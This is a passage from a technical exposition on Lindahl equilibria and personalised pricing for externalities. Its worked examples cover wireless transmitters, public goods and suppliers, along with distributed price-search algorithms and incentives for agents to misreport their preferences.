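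A fixed rebate avoids the problem, but the operator has to know the revenue in advance. If it expected a multiplier of 5 and promised each agent 15, it would be 9 short. The operator can avoid this by giving each agent 3 units of the capacity and letting them trade at mu. Agent 1 buys 1 unit from agent 3, agent 2 uses exactly what it has, and the payments for noise stay as before. The payoffs are the same as with a rebate of 12, and the shares pay out exactly what the capacity earns, whatever mu turns out to be. However, the shares give their owners an interest in the price, which matters once agents can influence it.

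### The split is a separate choice

Any other division of the 36 among the agents would support the same actions. If agent 1 owned all 9 units of capacity, it would receive the whole 36, and the three agents' payoffs would be 47.25, 9.5 and 8.25. Rebates of about 10.42, 12.17 and 13.42 would instead give each agent about 21.67. In Sharma and Teneketzis's planner's problem, too, any taxes that sum to zero can accompany an optimal action profile. Their tax rules make the taxes sum to zero for every set of messages, even away from equilibrium.

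Moving to personal prices raises the total payoff but may leave an agent worse off. Suppose the transmitters have been paying the common price of 7 and sharing the revenue of 63 equally. They use (5, 3, 1), and their payoffs are 31, 19 and 13. Under personal prices with equal rebates, agent 1's payoff falls to 23.25, because that agent now pays for noise that used to be free. Agents 2 and 3 gain 2.5 and 7.25. Agent 1 would vote against the change, although it adds 2 to the total.

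Rebates of 20.42, 10.17 and 5.42 would leave every agent 0.67 better off than before. They favour the transmitter that causes the most noise, which some people would call unfair. The optimality conditions don't determine which split is fair, because they are the same for every split.

### Would anyone rather stay out?

Theorem 1(a) of Sharma and Teneketzis guarantees that no user ends up worse off than with no actions and no payments. In their message game, the operator sets each action to the average of the proposals for it, so a user can obtain any profile of the actions that affect it, whatever the others have proposed. It could set all those actions to zero and, at its personal prices, pay nothing. The equilibrium is at least as good for the user as any profile it could request, including this one.

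For the transmitters, the guarantee means payoffs of at least zero, and even without rebates they get 11.25, 9.5 and 8.25. Whether zero is the right comparison depends on what happens to an agent that refuses to take part. Sharma and Teneketzis assume that it leaves the system and is no longer affected by the others' actions. This fits a phone that is switched off, because it isn't trying to receive a signal that noise could spoil. They also require each action in the remaining network to affect at least three users, so if one member of a group of three leaves, the theorem no longer covers the other two.

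#### Leaving and still hearing the noise

If agent 3 gives up its power but the noise still harms it, the other two choose what is best for the pair, about (5.17, 3.83), and agent 3 gets about −10.35. It would therefore rather take part even with an entry fee of 18, which would lower its payoff from 8.25 to −9.75. Because its alternative is so bad, agent 3's willingness to join is weak evidence that it is getting a good deal.

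Xie and colleagues also conclude that participants are willing to cooperate, because a supplier's best choice is the same whether it acts for itself or follows the coordinated plan. This explains why a supplier keeps to the plan, but to join, it also needs pay that covers its costs. In the example, the three suppliers earn 9.39, 5.56 and 2.72 more than they spend.

#### Leaving and still enjoying the benefit

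Benefits that nobody can withhold create the opposite problem. In Lindahl's example, the richer group of taxpayers pays 8 per unit and the poorer group pays 2. They agree on 4 units, and each group gains 8. If the poorer group refuses to take part, the richer group pays the full 10 per unit and buys only 2 units. The poorer group prefers this because it gets those 2 units free, a gain of 10 instead of 8.

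Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, show how general the incentive to stay out is. In one of their examples, two agents start with 3 and 4 units of money, and the public good costs 1 per unit. Agent 1's utility is the money it keeps plus 2 ln y, where y is the amount of the public good, and agent 2's is the money it keeps plus 3 ln y. At the Lindahl equilibrium they contribute 2 and 3, so y is 5 and agent 1's utility is 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. If agent 1 stays out, agent 2 still provides 3 units, and agent 1's utility is 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.20. Similarly, if agent 1 takes part, agent 2's utility is about 6.08 if it stays out and 5.83 if it joins.

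In Lindahl's example, a fixed transfer of 3 from the richer group to the poorer group would make both prefer to take part, because the poorer group would then get 11 and the richer group 5. If the richer group left, the poorer group would buy nothing. No transfer can do this for Saijo and Yamato's two agents, because they would need a total of more than 11.27 to take part and the optimum gives them only 10.05.

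Saijo and Yamato prove that, for utilities of this logarithmic form, at least one agent always prefers to stay out, no matter how many there are. An agent gains by joining only if its contribution is at least 1.72 times the combined contribution of all the others. With two or more agents of each type, no agent meets this condition. The proof covers every scheme whose equilibria are exactly the Lindahl allocations for those who take part, so a better rule for finding the prices does not help. With other utilities, some agents may want to join, but the range of such cases shrinks as the group grows.

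A designer who controls supply can avoid this impossibility. According to *Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry* (2019), the key assumption behind it is that consumers can produce the public good themselves, without the scheme. If only one supplier could provide the taxpayers' service, it could announce that it will provide nothing unless both groups sign. The poorer group would then compare 8 from signing with zero from refusing. But if that group refused, the richer group would still be willing to pay for 2 units, and the supplier would have to refuse to sell them.

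### Groups that could do better alone

Even if no agent would gain by leaving a scheme alone, a group might gain by leaving together. An outcome is in the core if no group can do better on its own. Foley (1970) proved in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* that a Lindahl equilibrium exists and lies in the core. The version that *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* attributes to Foley uses the weak core, where no group can spend its own endowments in a way that all its members prefer.

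When goods are beneficial, no group can pay on its own for other amounts that all its members prefer. Each member would have asked for such amounts if it had enough money at its personal prices, so they must cost each member more than it has. The members' bills would therefore add up to more than the group's money. Outsiders' prices are zero or more, so the members' prices for each good add up to no more than its cost. The amounts therefore cost at least as much as the members' bills combined, which is more than the group can pay.

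This is consistent with Saijo and Yamato, because the core depends only on what a group can achieve with its own money, not on what a departing agent gets free from those who stay.

The argument fails for harms, because the outsiders' prices are then negative. In the price table, agents 1 and 2 together pay 8 − 2 = 6 per unit of a_1, while the unit of supply costs only 4. They can save money by leaving agent 3 out and no longer compensating it. If each agent owns 3 units of capacity, agents 1 and 2 can pool their 6 units and use 3.67 and 2.33 respectively. Even if agent 3 transmits at 3 units, the pair gets 48.67 by leaving, more than the 44.75 it gets with equal rebates.

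Bergstrom and Rader describe this difficulty using the alpha-core, where a group has a valid objection only if it can secure more for its members whatever the outsiders do. In the example, agents 1 and 2 have such an objection to the Lindahl payoffs of 23.25, 21.5 and 20.25, since the most harm agent 3 can do them is to use its 3 units. The Lindahl payoffs are therefore not in the alpha-core. Only one division of the 65 survives every objection, with payoffs of 28.33, 20.33 and 16.33. *An economic approach to social choice*, by Bergstrom and Rader, gives another example to show that the alpha-core need not contain any Lindahl equilibrium.

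They add that Lindahl equilibria do lie in the alpha-core if suitable restrictions stop groups from inflicting harm. For example, if departing agents must still settle noise payments at the personal prices, agents 1 and 2 would get at most 43.88 by leaving, less than the 44.75 they get by staying.

### Harmful decisions without money

Some burdens cannot be settled in cash, as when a town must choose where to put a landfill or which districts lose electricity and when. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) defines a Lindahl equilibrium for such decisions. The town chooses a lottery over the possible plans, and the harm to each person depends on which plan is drawn.

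The prices in this version are credits towards a quota, so a plan that hurts somebody can carry a positive price for that person. Each of the n people must collect at least 1/n in credits and does so at the lowest cost to themselves. In equilibrium, everyone picks the same lottery. Each plan's credits, summed over all n people, must be at least 1, and exactly 1 if the lottery uses the plan. An earlier definition allowed outcomes in which one person could suffer more with no benefit to anyone. A further condition, for people whose cost is zero, rules these out.

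Equilibria always exist, but they need not be fair. If two people have one chore to do, giving all of it to one of them is an equilibrium. Cookson and colleagues therefore look at equilibria in which everyone bears some cost. These have a fairness property, but they can give strange results. Suppose two people object to plan 1 and one person objects to plan 2, each with a cost of 1. The only such equilibrium uses plan 1 two thirds of the time, because its two objectors split the credits for it and need twice as much of it to fill their quotas. With k objectors to plan 1, its share is k/(k + 1), so a larger group gets the plan it objects to more often.

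Plan 1 costs 2 in total and plan 2 costs 1. If people could pay each other, the planner would always use plan 2, and the first two people could compensate the third. The lottery has an expected total cost of 1.67.

The core is also hard to define here, because a group that picks its own plan imposes it on everyone else. Cookson and colleagues propose two versions:

- In the bounded-externality core, the more cost a group's alternative imposes on outsiders, the less the group may discount its own costs when it objects.
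- In the completion core, a group controls a share of the lottery in proportion to its size, and each member assumes that the rest goes to the plan it likes least.

Equilibria in which everyone bears some cost always lie in the bounded-externality core. They can fall outside the completion core, as in the example with three people, where the completion core uses plan 1 only a third of the time. Both versions hold if, for each person, some plan burdens only that person. Such equilibria then always exist, and nobody in them bears more than 1/n of the worst cost they could face. Chores meet this condition because one person can do them alone, but landfills usually don't because they have several neighbours.

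### When the optimum depends on who holds the money

Everything so far about rebates assumes quasi-linear utility. Without it, a transfer changes what agents want, and the planner no longer has a single optimum.

In Saijo and Yamato's other main example, two agents have 10 and 20 units of money, and their utilities lead them to spend 50% and 30% of it on the public good. The Lindahl equilibrium provides 5 + 6 = 11 units. Moving 10 units of money from agent 2 to agent 1 raises this to 10 + 3 = 13. Agent 1's price per unit rises from 0.45 to 0.77, and agent 2's falls from 0.55 to 0.23. Both outcomes are efficient. With the earlier logarithmic quasi-linear utilities, the agents provide 5 units whoever holds the money, as long as each can afford its contribution.

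A designer therefore has to decide how wealth is distributed before calculating the prices, or calculate both together. A rebate transfers wealth, so it changes the agents' demands, which changes the prices.

Li and colleagues find that a Lindahl equilibrium in their economy can leave some consumers worse off than an ordinary market would, especially those who used to benefit from others for free. In their opening example, two consumers each start with one unit of each of two goods, and each one's utility rises with the product of the amounts it enjoys. If consumer 1 again gets a benefit of 0.4 from each unit of the second good that consumer 2 uses, then in an ordinary market consumer 1 enjoys 1.09 units of the first good and the equivalent of 1.33 of the second. At personal prices it has to pay for the benefit, and it enjoys only 1 of each. Consumer 2 gains, going from 0.91 units of the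 first good and 1.11 of the second to 1 and 1.67.

If consumer 2 also hands over about a fifth of its wealth, both consumers are better off than in the market. Consumer 1 then enjoys 1.21 units of each good, and consumer 2 has 0.79 of the first and 1.32 of the second. Consumer 2 used 1.67 units of the second good without the transfer, so the transfer changes the efficient outcome as well as the split.

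## Finding the prices when utilities are private

Every price so far was computed from known utilities. The formulas for personal prices and own-action prices both use the central optimum, which a planner cannot find without knowing the utilities.

A coordinator can instead search for the prices. It announces prices, asks the agents what they would choose, and raises the price of whatever they ask for too much of. It can stop when all the agents ask for the same profile and the other optimality conditions given earlier hold, however it found the prices. For now, we assume that the agents answer truthfully as price-takers, each naming its best choice at the current prices.

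### The adjustment rule

The rule uses the local copies x_ij, the amount of agent j's action that agent i would like. Each round has four steps:

1. The coordinator announces mu and the price l_ij that each agent pays on each other agent's action.
2. It rebuilds each agent's price on its own action, p_i = mu − (the sum of l_ki over all the other agents k).
3. Each agent i reports the action a_i it would take at that price and the copies x_ij it would like.
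4. The coordinator adds s(x_ij − a_j) to each price l_ij, and adds s times the excess over capacity to mu. If mu would fall below zero, it sets mu to zero.

The number s is the step size. When agent i asks for more of agent j's action than agent j chooses, l_ij rises. For a harmful action l_ij is negative, so a rise means less compensation. Step 2 makes every column add up to mu in every round, so the remaining conditions are that the agents agree on the actions and that those actions fit the supply.

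In the three-transmitter example, all prices start at zero and the step size is 0.2. Agents 1, 2 and 3 request 12, 10 and 8 units of power for themselves, and each wants the others to use none. The requests total 30 units, 21 more than the supply, so mu rises to 0.2 × 21 = 4.2. Agent 2 wants agent 1 to use 0 units rather than 12, so l_21 becomes 0.2 × (0 − 12) = −2.4, and l_31 becomes −2.4 for the same reason. Agent 1's own price is now 4.2 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 9, and at that price it requests only 3 units.

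In the second round, the prices have moved too far. At 2.4 per unit, agents 2 and 3 would each accept 4.8 units of agent 1's power, but agent 1 uses only 3, so their compensation falls by 0.2 × 1.8 to 2.04 per unit. Total power is 5.4, so mu falls by 0.2 × 3.6 to 3.48.

| After round | mu | Compensation per unit of a_1, a_2, a_3 | Powers wanted at these prices | Total power | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
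| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 10, 8 | 30 | 154 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.4, 2, 1.6 | 3, 1.8, 0.6 | 5.4 | 68.74 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 2.04, 1.56, 1.08 | 4.44, 3.4, 2.36 | 10.2 | 65.26 |
| 3 | 3.72 | 2.11, 1.62, 1.12 | 4.06, 3.05, 2.04 | 9.14 | 65.08 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 2.02, 1.52, 1.02 | 4.02, 3.02, 2.02 | 9.06 | 65.00 |
| Limit | 4 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 65 |

Both agents that hear a given transmitter receive the same compensation, because in this example the noise harms them equally.

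### Why the rule works

The last column of the table is the upper bound from the duality-gap test, which is the sum of the agents' largest surpluses plus mu times the supply. It falls to the best total of 65 exactly when the prices support the optimum. Finding supporting prices therefore means minimising this bound, which is called the dual problem.

The agents' answers give the slope of the bound. If mu rises slightly, the supply term grows by 9 per unit, while each agent pays more for its own power and loses surplus at the rate a_i. (Each agent also changes its choice a little, but near its best choice this has no first-order effect on its surplus.) The slope is therefore 9 − (a_1 + a_2 + a_3), the unused supply. If l_21 rises instead, agent 2 loses x_21 per unit, and agent 1, whose own price falls by the same amount, gains a_1, so the slope is a_1 − x_21. The rule lowers each price by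 s times its slope, which is gradient descent, and nobody needs to know the function being minimised.

This approach is called dual decomposition because fixed prices break the planner's problem into one small problem for each agent. *Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang et al., 2007) lists the properties that make this possible in data networks. The important ones are that total utility is a sum of terms that each involve only one user's variables, that the constraints are additive across users, and that the duality gap is zero. Externalities violate the first property, and the copies restore it.

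When the duality gap is not zero, the descent still finds the lowest bound, because the dual problem is always convex, as Palomar notes. But the prices it finds do not lead the agents to the central optimum. For example, when transmitter 1 has a start-up cost of 10, the bound is lowest at an own price that leaves the transmitter indifferent between silence and transmitting. Its choice changes whenever the price crosses that point, so its answers keep switching between the two however long the coordinator continues.

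### The size of the step

Demand is linear in the three-transmitter example, so we can track the price errors exactly. If mu and the compensation rates are all too high, the errors add up in the agents' own prices, the agents react strongly, and each round multiplies the error by 1 − 6s. If mu is too low and the compensation rates are too high by a third as much, the errors mostly cancel, the agents barely react, and each round multiplies the error by 1 − s. With a step size of s = 0.2, these factors are −0.2 and 0.8, which is why the table shows sharp changes at first and then slow convergence.

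A step of 1/3 makes the first factor −1, so the process converges only for smaller steps. A step of 2/7 minimizes the larger factor in absolute value, making the factors −5/7 and 5/7. This step is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest rates, 1 and 6. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Networked Optimization* (2012) has a formula of the same form for consensus iterations, in which networked computers bring their numbers into agreement.

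The step size that is best in the worst case may not be best for a particular starting point. When prices start at zero, most of the initial error shrinks quickly at moderate steps. After ten rounds, total power exceeds the supply by 0.06 with a step of 0.2 and by 0.23 with a step of 2/7. The larger step does better only after about twenty rounds.

At a step of 0.4 the process never settles. The first update raises the upper bound from 154 to 174, and the prices are then so high that nobody transmits. Total power in successive rounds is 30, 0, 10.8, 3.8, 14.6, 1.0, 19.2 and 0. The total then approaches a cycle of 18 units in one round and none in the next. If power could be negative, the swings would grow by 40% every round. Because it cannot, the swings stay bounded but do not die out.

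The coordinator can't calculate the safe range in advance, because it depends on how sharply marginal values change, which is part of the agents' private information. It can use a small step and search slowly, or shrink the step as it goes. Palomar gives the step size (1 + m)/(t + m) for round t, where m is a fixed number. With this rule, the search reaches the optimal value if the gradients stay bounded. With a constant step, the same guarantee requires a smooth bound and a small enough step.

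Where agents have several equally good choices, the bound has kinks, and a constant step only brings the prices close to their optimal values. In the first example, transmitter 1 loses exactly 2 for each unit of transmitter 2's power. When compensation is below 2, it asks transmitter 2 for zero power, and when compensation is above 2, it asks for the most it may request, say 9 units. If transmitter 2 keeps using 3 units and the step is 0.1, compensation goes from 1.9 to 2.2, then to 1.6, then back to 1.9. Transmitter 1's requests repeat the pattern 0, 9, 0 and average 3, the amount transmitter 2 uses. Chiang et al. report a similar result for routing and scheduling in wireless networks. With a small enough constant step, the running averages come as close to the optimum as one likes, even though individual rounds do not.

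### Who sends what to whom

A central coordinator is convenient but unnecessary. Tan, Palomar and Chiang (2006), in *Distributed Optimization of Coupled Systems With Applications to Network Utility Maximization*, treated networks whose users cooperate or compete through their utilities. The method became known as consistency pricing, since the extra prices exist to make copies consistent with actions. In the version that Chiang et al. set out, the work falls to those who already have the information:

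- Each shared resource updates its own mu by comparing its load with its capacity.
- Each agent announces its own action, and keeps its copies of the others' actions to itself.
- Agent i updates l_ij from its copy and agent j's announced action, then sends the new price to agent j, who needs it to work out its own price.

Agents can sometimes learn mu without a message. In a data network, a queue grows at a link whenever traffic exceeds capacity, so the waiting time behaves like the multiplier and senders can measure it. No physical quantity reveals the prices on agreement in this way, so any two agents that affect each other need a channel between them. With three transmitters, each round requires three announced powers and six prices besides mu.

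Chiang et al. require strictly concave utilities and convex limits, which rule out the jumps in transmitter 1's answers. They also let the two kinds of price move at different speeds, and in one version the agents settle their compensation rates completely before mu moves again. With steps chosen to suit the example, this takes few updates. Starting from zero, a step of 1/4 on the compensation rates brings the transmitters into agreement on (6, 5, 4), the optimum for an unlimited supply. They are then 6 units over the limit, and a step of 2/3 takes mu straight to 4. One more update of the compensation rates gives (4, 3, 2). Choosing those steps in advance requires knowing almost enough to find the optimum without the search, but the example shows that the two couplings can need quite different steps.

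*Efficient and Fair Collaborative Mobile Internet Access* (Iosifidis, Gao and colleagues, 2016) combines consistency pricing with prices on shared limits for phones that relay each other's traffic. Its objective couples the users because it comes from a bargaining solution that divides the gains from cooperation. In a typical simulated scenario with six users, sharing raised the total traffic served by 30% on average. This gain comes from sharing connections, and a central planner with full information would have achieved the same.

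Mota (2013), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms For Distributed Optimization*, judges algorithms by how many communications they take, on the grounds that communication is often the slowest operation in a network and often the one that uses the most energy. The communication savings come from problems in which each agent's cost function depends on only some of the variables.

### Pricing the harm that has already happened

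Under consistency pricing, agents must say how much of someone else's action they would want at a given price. Radio receivers may answer all or nothing, because the harm from interference levels off. In *Distributed Interference Compensation for Wireless Networks*, Huang, Berry and Honig (2006) avoid this question by having each receiver announce how much utility it loses per extra unit of interference at the current power levels. Each transmitter multiplies each announced figure by how strongly its signal reaches that receiver, adds up the results, and uses the sum as the price of its own power.

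Each receiver needs to announce only one price because interference from different transmitters adds up there. The harm from any transmitter is that price scaled by the strength of its signal at the receiver, so n announcements are enough to convey all the personal prices l_ij for n users. A transmitter needs to know its own utility, signal quality and channel, the announced prices, and how strongly its signal reaches the other receivers. It can estimate the last from beacons that the receivers broadcast. The users need not update at the same time, and sending the prices only to nearby transmitters made little difference in simulations.

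Total utility may again fail to be concave in the power levels, so a resting point of the process need not be the optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that the process converges to a unique optimum from any start if every user transmits at or above some minimum power and marginal utility falls at a suitable rate as signal quality improves. For utility U(q) at a signal-to-noise ratio q, the ratio −qU″(q)/U′(q) must stay within a range strictly inside the interval from 1 to 2. For log(q), the ratio is exactly 1, and a separate proof covers this case. For the standard data rate, log(1 + q), the ratio is q/(1 + q), which is below 1, so the general guarantee does not apply.

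In simulations of ten users with logarithmic utilities, this method converged about ten times faster than a gradient method, which often failed to converge with step sizes above 0.01. It was faster because a user who jumps to its best response makes big moves when far from the optimum and small ones when close to it. When users split their power among several frequency bands, each user also adjusts a price on its own power budget, which again plays the role of mu.

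All of this relies on users cooperating. A receiver that could choose its announced price would set it high enough to push everyone else down to their lowest power. Huang and colleagues suggest building the pricing rule into handsets, where users would find it hard to change.

### Faster searches

In *An Asynchronous Fixed-Point Algorithm for Resource Sharing with Coupled Objectives*, Niu and Li attribute the slow convergence of consistency pricing to its small gradient steps. In their setting, each user has a private utility for its own share of a resource, and the users jointly cause a cost that the provider knows. In each round, the provider sets each user's price to the marginal cost of that user's share at the latest requests, or to a weighted average of that marginal cost and the old price. This works when the users' marginal values change faster than the marginal cost does. When the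 reverse holds, the users instead announce their marginal values and the provider decides the quantities.

The transmitter example is exactly on the boundary. With mu held at 4, agent 1's price is 4 plus the marginal harm at its latest power, and that harm equals a_1. At a power of 8 the price is 12, so agent 1 switches off. The price then drops to 4, agent 1 returns to 8, and the cycle repeats forever. If each new price is instead the average of the old price and the price this rule gives, it reaches the correct value of 8 in one round from any starting price up to 12.

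In a test on real demand records for cloud bandwidth, Niu and Li's method took fewer rounds than either consistency pricing or ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. ADMM adds a penalty to each agent's problem that grows with the square of that agent's disagreement with the others. The penalty steadies the agents' answers, which allows larger steps. But it doesn't correspond to any price, and a selfish agent has no reason to include it. Niu and Li therefore argue that ADMM assumes more cooperation than a pricing scheme does.

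The objection applies to the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, which belongs to the ADMM family and handles both kinds of coupling without a coordinator. Every participant holds a copy of the whole plan, its own estimate of the multiplier and its own estimate of how far the group is from its requirement, averaged over participants. In each round it does the following:

1. It averages its two estimates with those of its neighbours in the communication network.
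2. It chooses a new copy of the plan that keeps its own cost low, with penalties for straying from its neighbours' copies and for worsening the shortfall.
3. It adjusts its shortfall estimate by the change in its own contribution, and its multiplier by a step times the new shortfall estimate.
4. It sends its neighbours a combination of its new and old copies.

The adjustment in step 3 keeps the average of the participants' shortfall estimates equal to the true figure, although no participant sees the total. Xie and colleagues prove that the plan converges to the optimum and that all the multiplier estimates converge to the same correct value. They assume that costs are convex in the whole plan, each participant's own choices are bounded, optimal multipliers exist, and the network connects everyone. Their proof gives no convergence rate.

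They tested it on shipping problems with 4, 10 and 20 suppliers, who had 48, 1,000 and 4,800 amounts to decide in total. At every size, it approached the lowest cost faster than four earlier algorithms (DPMM, IPLUX, Tracking-ADMM and DC-ADMM) and came closer to meeting the requirements after the same number of rounds. But counting rounds leaves out some of the work, because with 20 suppliers each holding a copy of 4,800 amounts, the group has to keep 96,000 numbers in agreement.

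This calculation also differs from selfish behaviour because a supplier that follows the algorithm minimises a stand-in for its own cost. A supplier's actual congestion cost is not convex in everybody's amounts, so Xie and colleagues instead give each supplier a fixed share of every road's total congestion cost. On the road shared by the three suppliers, each would carry a third. The shares are convex and add up to the same total. Calculating the shadow prices afterwards, from the finished plan, requires the multiplier, which everyone has by then, and each supplier's marginal harm from the others' shipments at that plan, which only that supplier can work out from its actual costs.

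### Searching with fixed budgets

When agents have fixed budgets instead of quasi-linear utility, the search for prices can run without a step size. Suppose two residents each have 1 to spend on public projects. Resident 1 cares only about the park. Resident 2 gains 1 per unit spent on the park and 3 per unit spent on the library. Total spending starts at 1 on each project. In every round, each resident divides their budget in proportion to the benefit they currently get from each project. In the first round, resident 2 gets 1 from the park and 3 from the library, so they put a quarter of their budget into the park. Total spending on the park rises from 1 to 1.25, 1.36 and 1.41 over the first three rounds, and approaches 1.5.

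At that point resident 1 pays two thirds of the price of each unit of park and resident 2 pays one third, while resident 2 pays the full price of the library. One unit of resident 2's money buys either 3 units of park or 1 unit of library, and resident 2 values these two purchases equally, so neither resident wants a different plan. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, and it gives the largest product of the two utilities among all ways to spend the 2 units of money.

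*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* explains this process as a version of gradient descent on a convex problem. It also shows that solving the same problem with a cap on each project's funding gives a Lindahl equilibrium for the capped case. Earlier proofs that such equilibria exist used fixed-point arguments, which give no efficient way of finding one. The paper assumes utilities that are linear in the spending on each project, and its convex problem maximises a different quantity from the planner's total, so it doesn't replace the price search for agents with quasi-linear utilities.

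### Limits broken before convergence

While a price search runs, total demand can be above or below the supply. The transmitters in the example first ask for 30 units when the supply is 9, and from the second update onwards they always ask for slightly too much. A data network can hold the excess in a queue, but a power supply can't, so the agents should not act on their answers until the search ends, or somebody has to cut them back.

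Scaling demands down to fit the supply loses little utility once the prices are roughly right. After the second round, the transmitters demand 4.44, 3.4 and 2.36 units. Reducing each by the same proportion gives about (3.92, 3, 2.08), with a total utility of 64.99.

The coordinator can instead allocate the resource directly and have the agents reply with their marginal values, which Palomar calls primal decomposition. Suppose it gives each transmitter 3 units. The transmitters' marginal values for the three actions, added up by column, are 6, 4 and 2, as in the earlier example of false agreement at (3, 3, 3). If the coordinator changes each allocation by half the difference between its column total and the average of 4, it reaches (4, 3, 2) in one step without ever handing out more than 9 units. The marginal values the agents report at that allocation are the personal prices. This method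 needs a central party because each agent's new share depends on every agent's report, and the agents have to accept their shares until the search is over.

### What the messages reveal

None of these methods requires an agent to report its utility function, but the agent's answers reveal parts of it. Agent 1 wants 12 units at a price of 0 and 3 units at a price of 9. Its marginal value is linear in its own power, so these two answers determine it. If the marginal value were curved, each round would reveal one more point on the curve, and the later points would cluster near the optimum, leaving the rest of the curve hidden.

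Anyone who knows the step size can work out the private copies from the prices and the amounts used. Suppose agent 1 uses 3 units and the price l_21 goes from −2.4 to −2.04 at a step of 0.2. An observer can divide the change of 0.36 by 0.2 and add 3 to find that agent 2 would have accepted 4.8 units, and that its marginal harm at 4.8 units is 2.4. An observer learns only the marginal harm at the current level of noise from an interference price, although a series of prices at different levels could be used to plot the same marginal-harm curve. Xie and colleagues' participants exchange combinations of successive copies of the whole plan, so a neighbour that knows the starting copy can recover every later one, including the sender's intended shipments.

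An agent that has pieced together the others' curves in this way can also calculate how the prices would change if it gave a false answer.

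## Agents who can influence their own price

Only agent 3 knows how much the other transmitters' noise harms it, and its personal prices on their power equal the marginal harm it reports. As Arrow noted, such a market has only one buyer and one seller, so the buyer has no competitors to stop it from influencing the price.

### What a lie can earn

Suppose the coordinator calculates the optimum and the prices from the agents' reports. Agents 1 and 2 tell the truth, but agent 3 claims that noise does it twice as much harm as it really does. The planner's conditions then become

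12 − 2.5a_1 = mu, 10 − 2.5a_2 = mu, 8 − 2a_3 = mu.

With 9 units of supply, mu falls from 4 to about 2.92 and the outcome moves from (4, 3, 2) to about (3.63, 2.83, 2.54). Agent 3's compensation rises from 2 to 3.63 per unit of agent 1's power and from 1.5 to 2.83 per unit of agent 2's power. Its total compensation rises from 12.5 to 21.2, although it hears less noise. The table shows each agent's true payoff when the operator returns the revenue in equal shares.

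| Harm that agent 3 reports | Power used | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | (4, 3, 2) | 23.25 | 21.5 | 20.25 | 65 |
| Twice the truth | (3.63, 2.83, 2.54) | 18.97 | 17.68 | 27.89 | 64.55 |
| 5.8 times the truth | (2.73, 2.27, 4) | 9.01 | 8.44 | 41.40 | 58.85 |

Doubling its reported harm mostly moves money to agent 3 from the other two agents. Agent 3 gains 7.6, the others lose 8.1 between them, and the total drops by less than 1%. Agent 3 can gain more by exaggerating further. Among lies that multiply its harm by a constant, the most profitable factor is 5.8, at which mu reaches zero and the total falls by more than 6.

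The earlier test for optimality can't catch this, because all its conditions hold for the utilities that the agents reported.

### Why larger groups may not help

Adding more agents doesn't fix this problem for personal prices the way it usually does in an ordinary market, where each buyer then has less effect on the price. Suppose n residents share a service that costs 2n per unit, so a unit costs 6 for three residents and 200 for a hundred. Each resident values the x-th unit at 12 − x. If they are honest, each pays 2 per unit, asks for 10 units, and gains 50.

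Now one resident claims to value the x-th unit at only 10 − x. With three residents, the service shrinks to 9.33 units, the liar's price falls to 0.67, and the liar's gain rises to 62.2. With a hundred residents, the service shrinks only to 9.98 units, the price falls to 0.02, and the gain rises to 69.8. In a larger group, the others make up more of the missing contribution, so the liar gains more.

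The outcome is worse if everybody does this. Suppose each resident reports a value of r − x at service level x and can choose r freely. The resident then pays r − x per unit and is left with 12x − x²/2 − (r − x)x. Raising r by 1 raises x by only 1/n, so the best r satisfies 12 + x − r = nx. The residents are all alike, so each pays 2 per unit, which means r = x + 2 and x = 10/n. The service level is 3.33 units with three residents and 0.1 with a hundred.

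In *The Incentives for Correct Revelation of Preferences and the Number of Consumers* (1976), John Roberts made the general point that having more consumers makes honesty more attractive when they compete for private goods, but not necessarily when they share a public good.

Agents' influence over prices is less of a problem when the price is common to all of them than when each has a personal price. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis studied users who each offer money for capacity and receive a share in proportion to their offers. Users who take the price as given reach the optimum, as in the network of Kelly, Maulloo and Tan. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that users who anticipate their effect on the price still reach at least three quarters of the maximum total utility.

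A user that holds a fraction x of the capacity stops adding money when its marginal value times (1 − x) equals the price, because each addition also raises the price of what it holds. In the worst case, with one unit of capacity, one large user values capacity at 1 per unit and a crowd of tiny users values it at 1/2. The planner would give all of it to the large user, for a total value of 1. The crowd keeps the price at 1/2, so the large user stops at half the capacity, and the total value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

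The loss is usually much smaller. If the three transmitters moved to separate frequencies, so that they shared only the 9 units of supply, the planner would choose (5, 3, 1) for a total of 80.5. Bidding in this way would lead to about (3.90, 3.05, 2.05) and a total of 79.3, a loss of about 1.4%.

The bound assumes that each utility is concave, smooth, increasing and nonnegative at zero, and that users affect one another only through capacity. In networks with several links, it also requires users to make a separate offer for each link. The bound doesn't carry over to personal prices. In the residents' case with a hundred residents, each would gain 50 if all reported honestly, but gains only about 1 when each tells their best lie.

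### A supplier that hides its costs

Agents can manipulate own-action prices in the same way. In Xie and colleagues' example, three suppliers deliver 5 units in total, and supplier 1's private cost is 2 per unit. If supplier 1 claims a cost of 1 per unit, the calculated plan gives it 2.5 units instead of 13/6 and leaves 1.5 and 1 for the others. Xie and colleagues report that its profit rises from 9.38 to 12.5, but the second figure is calculated with the false cost. With the true cost, the profit is 10. The other two suppliers' profits fall from 5.56 to 4.5 and from 2.72 to 2, and the true total cost rises from 47.83 to 48.

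The payment per unit to supplier 1 is 13.5 in both cases. Because the total on the shared road is always 5, each unit costs the supplier 5 in congestion there, plus its private cost of 2. Its profit from delivering x units is 13.5x − 7x − x², or 6.5x − x², where x² is the cost of congestion on its own road. This profit peaks at x = 3.25, so the supplier wants a larger share of the work than the cheapest plan gives it. A price-taker would stop sooner because it would assume that its extra units add to the traffic on the shared road, whereas the liar knows that the plan will cut the others' deliveries by the same amount.

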